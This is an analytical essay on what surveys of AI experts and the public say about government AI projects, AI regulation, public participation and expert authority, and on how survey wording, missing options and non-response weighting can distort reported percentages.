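In one question, the experts ranked the four futures from most stabilising to most destabilising. This comes close to a preference, because CFR defined stability as a low likelihood of great-power conflict, crisis and disruption, and most people would like less of all three. But a diplomat from a small country could rank Regulated Bipolarity as the most stable future and still hate the idea of Washington and Beijing running the world's AI. CFR could have measured preferences directly by adding two more sliders for experts to mark where they would like the world to be. There was probably room for them, since the whole questionnaire takes only 10 to 12 minutes.

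### Will the US government build it?

A smaller group considered the single national project in more detail. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five specialists in American AI policy, some of whom had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA or the public-sector divisions of AI companies. They considered how likely it is that a government-led project will build the first AI system able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035.

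The organisers defined a government-led project strictly: the government had to decide when development started and stopped, and also had to acquire the finished model. If a president received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it at any time, but the company kept the model, the project would not count. A low forecast for a government-led project is therefore compatible with a lot of government oversight, including arrangements that would satisfy many people who want strong public control of AI.

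On average, participants gave a probability of 34 per cent. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy specialists 40. Participants also gave a range for what an ideally informed forecaster would say, and on average these ranges ran from 11 to 61 per cent. They divided the 34 per cent among five forms of project:

| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several labs | 14% |
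| One company builds the system under contract | 9% |
| A government lab builds it | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

They put the chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control such a project at 46 per cent. Multiplying the two averages (0.34 × 0.46) gives roughly a 16 per cent chance that the first such system comes from a project under military or intelligence control. Supporters of a public AI laboratory should probably say whether they would still support one under such control.

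Participants also saw data on how often the government had led earlier American innovations. The data covered 35 innovations, sorted into five overlapping kinds. The government had led 78 per cent of very expensive projects, 63 per cent of ambitious scientific ones, 57 per cent of technologies with both harmful and beneficial uses, 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies and 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs. A statistical tool that treated all five kinds as equally relevant gave a 59 per cent probability that the government would lead AI development. The participants' much lower figure suggests that they gave more weight to AI's own history, or to obstacles that the tool left out. They mentioned tight budgets, a preference for private enterprise and the possibility that AI would advance too fast for the government to organise anything.

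*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that most participants changed their forecasts little after discussion. They made a private forecast, read one another's pseudonymous forecasts and reasons, studied the historical figures, argued, and then forecast again. The first forecasts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the last ones (R² = 0.9), though that figure would be just as high if everyone had added 20 points. Perhaps participants had heard all the arguments before. Three hours is also short by the standards of Turoff, who found that opponents began to take one another seriously only in a third round.

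The 34 per cent is a probability and does not measure support, though it happens to be close to the share of AI experts who supported the Manhattan Project for AI.

The workshop's forecast took into account what participants thought the government would want, not what they wanted themselves. They expected officials to prefer signing contracts with companies to seizing them, partly on principle and partly because the government would need the companies' staff. Another reason for the organisers to keep forecasts separate from advocacy was that confident talk of an American project could lead other countries to start their own, and so help to bring the American project about.

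### Who should oversee the builders?

In the summer of 2023, when American politicians had only begun to debate AI laws, 213 computer science professors at leading American universities gave their views on who should regulate AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive survey*, 37 per cent chose a new federal agency, 22 per cent a global organisation or treaty, 16 per cent Congress and 4 per cent the White House, while 3 per cent, or about six people, chose the private sector.

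The most informative comparison since then comes from the Pew Research Center. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at one or more of 21 AI conferences. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues explain in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so this group is broader than people who write AI papers. Pew also surveyed 5,410 American adults.

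| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Worry more that government regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | About 60% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

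The agreement between experts and the public about oversight is more striking because they disagree sharply about whether AI will benefit them personally (76 per cent of the experts expected it to, compared with 24 per cent of the public). Among the experts, 56 per cent worried about too little regulation and 53 per cent doubted that the government could regulate well, so at least 9 per cent held both views. A new agency might appeal to them mainly because it would be separate from the existing government. However, these answers came before the 2024 presidential election, and a change of leaders can affect confidence in a government.

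British surveys suggest that the public would rather not leave AI safety to companies alone. In the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the most common answer, given by 41 per cent of people, was that an independent regulator should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely. A second wave in November 2024, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covered 3,513 people. In that wave, 58 per cent thought that a regulator and AI companies should share the responsibility, according to ITI (2025), the British professional body for translators and interpreters. Over three-quarters thought it very important for the government or regulators, not just companies, to have powers over safety.

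The University College London team found that AI researchers and the British public disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. Researchers were willing to hold creators responsible, but that does not settle who should ensure safe use, because a creator can be liable for harm while a regulator is responsible for preventing it.

### Whose voice?

"Experts want people to have a say in AI" could mean three very different things: that they want governments to listen to experts, that they want ordinary people to decide how AI is used, or that they want ordinary people to help decide what gets built. A government could satisfy the first wish by appointing a committee of professors, without giving the public any more representation.

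The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report on the London survey, states that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Upstream decisions concern the aims of research and the kind of systems to build, while downstream decisions come later, such as how a hospital or school should use an existing system. This suggests that researchers accept a public voice mainly after the largest choices have been made.

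Part of the reason may be the belief that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, which the report calls a "deficit model" of the public. Someone who believes this will think first of explaining AI to the public, and only later, if at all, of giving the public a vote. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much. But similar shares in every sector thought that most people don't understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand those risks.

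The researchers' own worries make that last belief hard to defend in full. The most common were malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. A computer scientist can say whether a model is able to write a convincing fake news story, but it takes other disciplines to study how many voters would believe it, or what happens to a town when its largest employer automates. Yet the London report also found that researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay little attention to social science, one of the main ways to find out what people value.

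Experts also cannot safely speak for the public. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans. The practitioners rated the values found in responsible AI guidelines as less important than the public did, and tended to prioritize different ones. A panel of practitioners setting priorities for everyone could therefore get them wrong, even when acting in good faith.

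Some researchers want more public involvement from the start. One was most worried that companies deploy AI "without asking opinion of general public". Only 0.1 per cent of the 3,718 answers the team coded were of this kind, or about four people. This isn't evidence that the rest oppose participation, because the question asked for a single greatest worry and participation is more a remedy than a danger.

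In Pew's survey, 57 per cent of experts say they want more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which can easily be mistaken for wanting a say in how AI is developed. They may want individual choices, such as being able to turn off a chatbot or having the right to refuse a face scan at the airport. A person could have all of these choices and still have no influence on whether a company trains a more powerful model next year.

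Pew also asked whose views the people who design AI take into account. Three-quarters of the experts thought designers considered men's views at least somewhat well, and 44 per cent said the same of women's. For racial and ethnic groups, the figures were 73 per cent for White adults, 50 for Asian adults, 27 for Black adults and 25 for Hispanic adults. These answers describe how the experts think AI is designed now, not how they want it to be designed. In Pew's interviews, though, a Hispanic expert whose department had no African American members wanted to recruit some "so they have a seat at the table". Hiring more widely would change which experts are heard, and might well improve the systems they build, but experts would still make the decisions.

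Supporters of giving the public a greater say argue that decisions about AI involve trade-offs between benefits and harms that fall on different people. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) argues that involving people in these decisions is increasingly urgent. Experts can use technical knowledge to estimate how large each effect would be, but not to decide how many lost jobs a better cancer test is worth. Opponents reply that public consultation is slow, that most people have no time to study the subject and that a few dedicated campaigners can dominate a meeting. Participation can also be a formality, as when a company invites a hundred citizens to discuss its plans but gives them no power over its decisions.

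The public seems to want more of a voice, at least in how AI is used. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a poll of more than 2,000 British adults, conducted for the innovation charity Nesta, about AI in services such as health and transport. Many wanted a greater say, and only 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. AI researchers are also willing to listen to the public about how AI is used.

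Countries can lack a voice too. Brandt and Segal point out that an agreement between the United States and China, which their experts thought the most likely route to binding rules, would leave most of the world out of the decisions. It would also give control of the rules to two governments that many people abroad do not trust with them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the median share of people across 25 countries who trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively was 37 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for China and 53 per cent for the European Union.

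Surveys of experts have some of the same imbalance. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 714 researchers in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60 per cent of them worked in China or India. The other 45 countries averaged about six respondents each, all of whom had to answer in English.

### Do experts favour institutions that would listen to them?

A sceptic might say that these preferences reflect the interests of the people who hold them. Professors favour an expert agency, which would need their expertise, university researchers think that industry has too much influence over research, and groups that promote open technology find that people favour it. Respondents may also be unusually eager for influence. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored an invitation to the large 2023 survey of AI authors, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*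 that such surveys are more likely to attract people who are "keen to have their voices heard".

The best support for the objection is Pew's comparison of experts by employer. Among those at colleges and universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. The 21-point gap is consistent with self-interest, but it has other possible causes. People who distrust companies may choose to work at universities, and people inside companies may know about safety work that outsiders don't see.

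Other results count against the objection. If company staff were simply defending their employers, we would expect them to have less faith in government regulation than academics, but the two groups had similar views. Nearly two in five company staff doubted their own sector, which is more credible than the same opinion from a rival. In the London survey, 43 per cent of industry researchers wanted AI companies to train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, even though that rule would be expensive for their employers. The figure for academics was only slightly higher, at 47 per cent.

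The two-thirds who would hold creators responsible also seem to have answered against their own interest, but this is weaker evidence because most of them worked in universities and may have imagined a chief executive being taken to court rather than themselves.

Comparing experts by employer can only reveal interests that differ between employers. Academics and company researchers agree that computer scientists best understand AI's risks, and both would gain status if governments believed it. The objection that experts' views reflect self-interest is strongest here, because no group in the sample had a reason to disagree. The same applies to the preference for involving the public only after the research is done, which protects all researchers' freedom.

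An expert's self-interest and knowledge can also be hard to separate. Among Pew's experts, 27 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men thought that AI designers took women's views into account. Women have more to gain from saying that designers neglect them, but they are also more likely to have noticed when it happened.

A survey could test the objection more directly by randomly varying who runs the institution. Researchers would ask some experts whether they support an AI agency run by computer scientists, and others whether they support one with the same powers run by judges, elected politicians or citizens chosen by lot. Higher support for the first version would show that experts care who is in charge, though they might sincerely believe that computer scientists would do the job better. To separate the two motives, the researchers could add a version run by computer scientists that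 barred the respondent's own employer and colleagues from taking part. Support should be almost as high as for the first version if experts trust the profession's knowledge, and noticeably lower if they mainly want influence.

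## What a reported percentage means

Most people see the results of an expert survey as a single percentage in a headline, and that percentage can mean different things. "23% of experts expect rapid progress" might mean that 23 in 100 experts think rapid progress is the most likely outcome. It might also mean that the average expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, in which case perhaps none of them thinks it likely.

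*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported two figures of 23 per cent. The first was the share of experts who expected AI to score at least 90 per cent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The second concerned rapid AI progress and was neither a share of experts nor, strictly speaking, a probability.

### The panel and its three scenarios

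The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts about AI every month. When the institute published the first results on 10 November 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answered the surveys.

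One question used the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that the institute later gave to economists. Even in the slow scenario, AI can compose a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label, plan and book a week-long family holiday, and resolve most customer complaints.

The institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress AI had made, not how likely each scenario was. It plans to put that choice to the panel in December 2030 so it can score the forecasts. On average, the experts predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would choose rapid progress and 28 per cent slow progress, leaving 49 per cent for moderate progress. But Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

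### A slow scenario that wasn't very slow

Four days after publication, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the choice of scenarios. Bouchard thought the slow scenario already described AGI or something close to it, whereas Murphy and colleagues had described it as a plateau with few improvements on the AI of 2025. Bouchard also thought the list needed a scenario in which progress more or less stopped. Panellists also had no "none of these" option.

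One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so they could choose the slow scenario even if they expected stagnation, or the rapid one if they expected even more progress than it described. The author said that a longer list would have tired people and made their answers worse, and that other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, but accepted that the report should have included the words "best matching" and promised to add them.

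This defence makes the question answerable, but the 28 per cent then combines future voters who will have seen AI stagnate with those who will have seen it become the capable assistant in the description, and nobody can separate the two groups afterwards.

AI has not stagnated so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew in the spring of 2026 from an hour and a half of a human expert's time to just over three hours. Still, a survey has to allow for opinions that later prove wrong. Bouchard also suspected that calling such a capable system "slow" would raise respondents' idea of normal progress. To measure that effect, the institute would have had to give a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios, but the published results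 come from a single version.

### Predicted votes are not probabilities

Bouchard also objected that a prediction about votes is not a probability. In an invented example, four experts all predict that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid".

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Predicted share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
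| A | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| B | 10% | 77% | 17% | 23% |
| C | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| D | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Expert B's answer, for example, is 0.10 × 77 + 0.90 × 17 = 23 per cent. Expert A thinks rapid progress is impossible but expects some colleagues to judge otherwise. Expert D thinks it quite likely but expects half the panel not to recognise it. Only Expert C, who trusts the panel completely, gives an answer equal to the probability they assign to rapid progress.

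Bouchard compared the question to asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since 2025. Nearly all of them will agree, so the share will be close to 0 or 100 per cent. A forecaster who puts the chance of an eruption at 51 per cent could sensibly answer 51 or 100. The better answer depends on the scoring, because 51 minimises the expected squared error and 100 minimises the expected absolute error. Probably few panellists worked this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading the question.

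The institute's researchers asked about votes because experts in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true. A direct forecast would then have no agreed outcome to score it against, whereas a metaprediction can be scored against the panel's vote. Ezra Karger, a co-author, also argued that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, and that asking panellists about their colleagues separates their own view from the panel's. These are good reasons for asking the question, but not for reporting the answer as a probability. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger pointed out that this was one question out of 18, and that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

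In the institute's economic survey, Karger and colleagues improved the question by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Experts A to D would have answered 0, 10, 23 and 40 per cent, if D expected the other half of the votes to be split between the two remaining scenarios. So the 14 per cent that economists gave the rapid scenario is a probability, though it still includes the chance that the panel misjudges what has happened. However, respondents first saw the LEAP experts' average predictions, and an economist with no firm opinion may have stayed close to them.

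In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Because of the question's wording, this figure can only be a probability.

### Preferences missing from the list

A missing scenario makes a forecast less precise, but in a question about preferences it can make a strategy appear to have support it doesn't have. Suppose 30 of 100 experts want AI development to stop altogether, but the survey doesn't offer that option. If they choose another strategy instead, the reported percentage will overstate support for it.

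| Strategy | What experts want | Result with no exit | Result with "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid development | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Open competition | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Shared decision-making | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| A halt | 30 | not offered | 15 chose "none" |

If the list has only the first three strategies, the 30 experts who want a halt choose shared decision-making as the least bad. A newspaper could then report that 45 per cent of experts want shared decision-making and that it is the most popular strategy, when it is really the least popular of the four. In the last column, half of those 30 tick a "none of these" box, but shared decision-making still gets twice its real support. Asking open-ended questions beforehand would have put the halt on the list.

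Interview reports, by contrast, can make support look too low. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports how many of its 17 interviewees held each view, but warns that the rest did not necessarily disagree, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. If six interviewees asked for stricter regulation, for example, that would mean at least six supported it.

### Two descriptions, 69 years apart

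The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another 774 the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the answers should have been similar.

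The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not a fluke. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. The question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, and the question about occupations did not. People who received the occupations question had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over, which may have made a distant date seem more natural. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* discusses several such explanations and finds none of them completely satisfactory.

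A second comparison asked about the same event in two ways, so the difference in the answers cannot come from researchers thinking of tasks and occupations as different things. Half of the respondents estimated the chance that machines would do every task within a given number of years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a given chance. The first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

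Most people who write about the survey mention only the date for tasks, 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis by AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, pools the two questions and gets 2073. That is fairer than quoting 2047 alone, but hardly anyone may believe in 2073. It lies between two sets of answers that should agree but don't, so readers learn more from seeing both dates.

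Estimates of small probabilities can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

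The 2023 researcher survey also had a median of 5 per cent for extinction or something similar. Scientific American describes the headlines that followed as variations on researchers thinking there was a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines left out how much researchers disagreed. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that bad. In the same survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, so a reassuring headline would have been as accurate as an alarming one.

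Wording affects stated preferences at least as much as it affects forecasts, and later events can't be used to check which wording was right. Researchers can randomly assign respondents to different wordings, as Grace and colleagues did, and publish all the results.

### Who didn't answer

Even when a question is well worded, the result describes only the people who replied. About 15 per cent of those invited took part in the 2023 survey, and a smaller share finished the economic one. If people who reply differ from people who don't, the result is wrong however many reply.

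In a hypothetical survey, researchers send 1,000 experts the question "Should AI development slow down?" If the experts who answer differ from the group invited, the researchers can correct part of the difference by reweighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample resembles that group.

| | University staff | Company staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
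| Replied | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Said yes | 48 (60%) | 18 (30%) | 66 (47%) |

Company staff were 20 per cent of those invited but 43 per cent of those who replied. To restore the balance, the researcher divides each group's share of the invitations by its share of the replies:

university staff: 0.80 / (80/140) = 1.40

company staff: 0.20 / (60/140) ≈ 0.47

Each university answer now counts as 1.40 answers and each company answer as 0.47. Support rises to 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 30 = 54 per cent, so reweighting alone has turned a minority into a majority.

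This correction has a price. When some answers count more than others, the result depends on fewer people, and a standard formula gives the size of an equally precise unweighted sample:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 140² / 169.9 ≈ 115.

The researcher has in effect lost 25 respondents.

Reweighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who replied are typical of those who didn't. Suppose only 40 per cent of the university staff want a slowdown, but supporters of a slowdown care more about the subject, so 15 per cent of them reply, compared with under 7 per cent of their colleagues. That would produce the 80 replies in the table, 48 of them in favour. If the company replies are typical, true support among all 1,000 experts is then 38 per cent. The raw figure of 47 per cent was already too high, and reweighting raised it further.

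People with more than 20 years' experience made up 57 per cent of the economists invited to the economic survey but 26 per cent of those who took part. Karger and colleagues gave them extra weight, which lowered the economists' median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 from 60 to 58.3 per cent. In the rapid scenario, the weighting lowered the forecast from 58 to 55 per cent, adding 3 points to the predicted fall in participation, although the economists' own uncertainty was much larger than 3 points.

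AI Impacts argues that non-response did little harm to the 2023 survey. Its *FAQ* reports that women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. If women and men differed by 10 percentage points on some question, women's lower response rate would shift the overall result by about a third of a point. A more serious worry is that people who fear AI were more likely to take part. But the invitation did not mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median chance of extinction as everyone else, 5 per cent.

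That is good evidence about the extinction figure. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the check on people who had hardly thought about the subject did not cover how fast they wanted AI to develop. Since 85 per cent of the invited researchers did not reply, the true share who wanted slower progress could in principle be anywhere from 5 to 90 per cent. Nobody believes the extremes, but trusting the reported 35 per cent requires a judgement about who replies to surveys, and margins of error do not account for that.

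### Does expertise give authority?

Even if a survey avoided all these problems and found that 60 per cent of AI experts wanted slower development, a government would still have to decide how much weight to give their preference.

In the *Republic*, Plato argues for deferring to experts by comparing a state to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and ignore the one person who knows how to navigate. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent political decisions, because incompetent ones harm those who had no control over them, and that better-informed citizens could reasonably have more power. AI looks like a strong case for this view because the subject is technical, mistakes could be permanent, and most voters have little time to study it. An expert's preference may also reflect knowledge that is hard to put into words, like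 an experienced doctor's feeling that something is wrong with a patient.

AI researchers may know how to reach an outcome without knowing which outcome people want. If anyone has expertise in choosing the outcome, it is probably people who study ethics. Peter Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that moral philosophers have an advantage because they know the arguments and have time to think about them. Expertise in AI does not give researchers that advantage. Grace and colleagues also caution that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's development.

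Being right about a question does not give someone the authority to decide it. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking but has no authority to order it. John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that ordinary people also have knowledge of their own. The person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. In practice, a government can defer to experts only if they agree, and in 2023 AI researchers were almost evenly divided over how fast AI should be developed.

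Many writers therefore think experts should describe the consequences of each policy and let others decide which consequences they prefer. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose society's aims and leave experts and officials to work out the means. Roger Pielke, a political scientist, distinguishes in *The Honest Broker* (2007) between experts who argue for one policy and experts who set out the whole range of options. On this view, "A one-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent and postpone new medicines by a year" is much more useful advice than "I want a one-year delay", because someone with different values can use the estimates too.

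In "Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?" (2013), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes a system of government based on this division. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would then choose the policies. For an AI licensing law, some traders would bet on what national welfare will be if the law passes, and others on what it will be if the law fails. The organisers would refund the bets on whichever case did not happen. If prices clearly implied a welfare score of 71 with the law and 69 without it, the law would pass. An AI expert would have one vote on values, like everyone else, but could make money from knowing more about the consequences. An expert who was confident and wrong would lose money, a penalty that survey respondents rarely face.

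Under the proposal, market prices would not reflect anything the representatives leave out of the measure, such as privacy or the independence of small countries. The prices are also conditional forecasts, so if governments tend to pass licensing laws only in dangerous times, the prices can mislead in the same way as the AI Pathways workshop's figures. They would probably also understate the chance of human extinction, the risk that worries many AI researchers most, because a trader who correctly bets on it cannot collect the winnings.

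Critics also doubt that anyone can separate facts from values so neatly. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. An evaluator who declares an AI model safe after a week of tests has made such a judgement on everyone's behalf. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do.

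Jeffrey's answer works well for a forecast such as "a 2 per cent chance that this model helps someone build a biological weapon". But the evaluator still chose to test for biological weapons rather than, say, harm to children, and chose when to stop testing. A legislature that wants only facts from its experts must therefore tell them in advance which harms to look for and which it considers worse, banning a safe model or approving a dangerous one.
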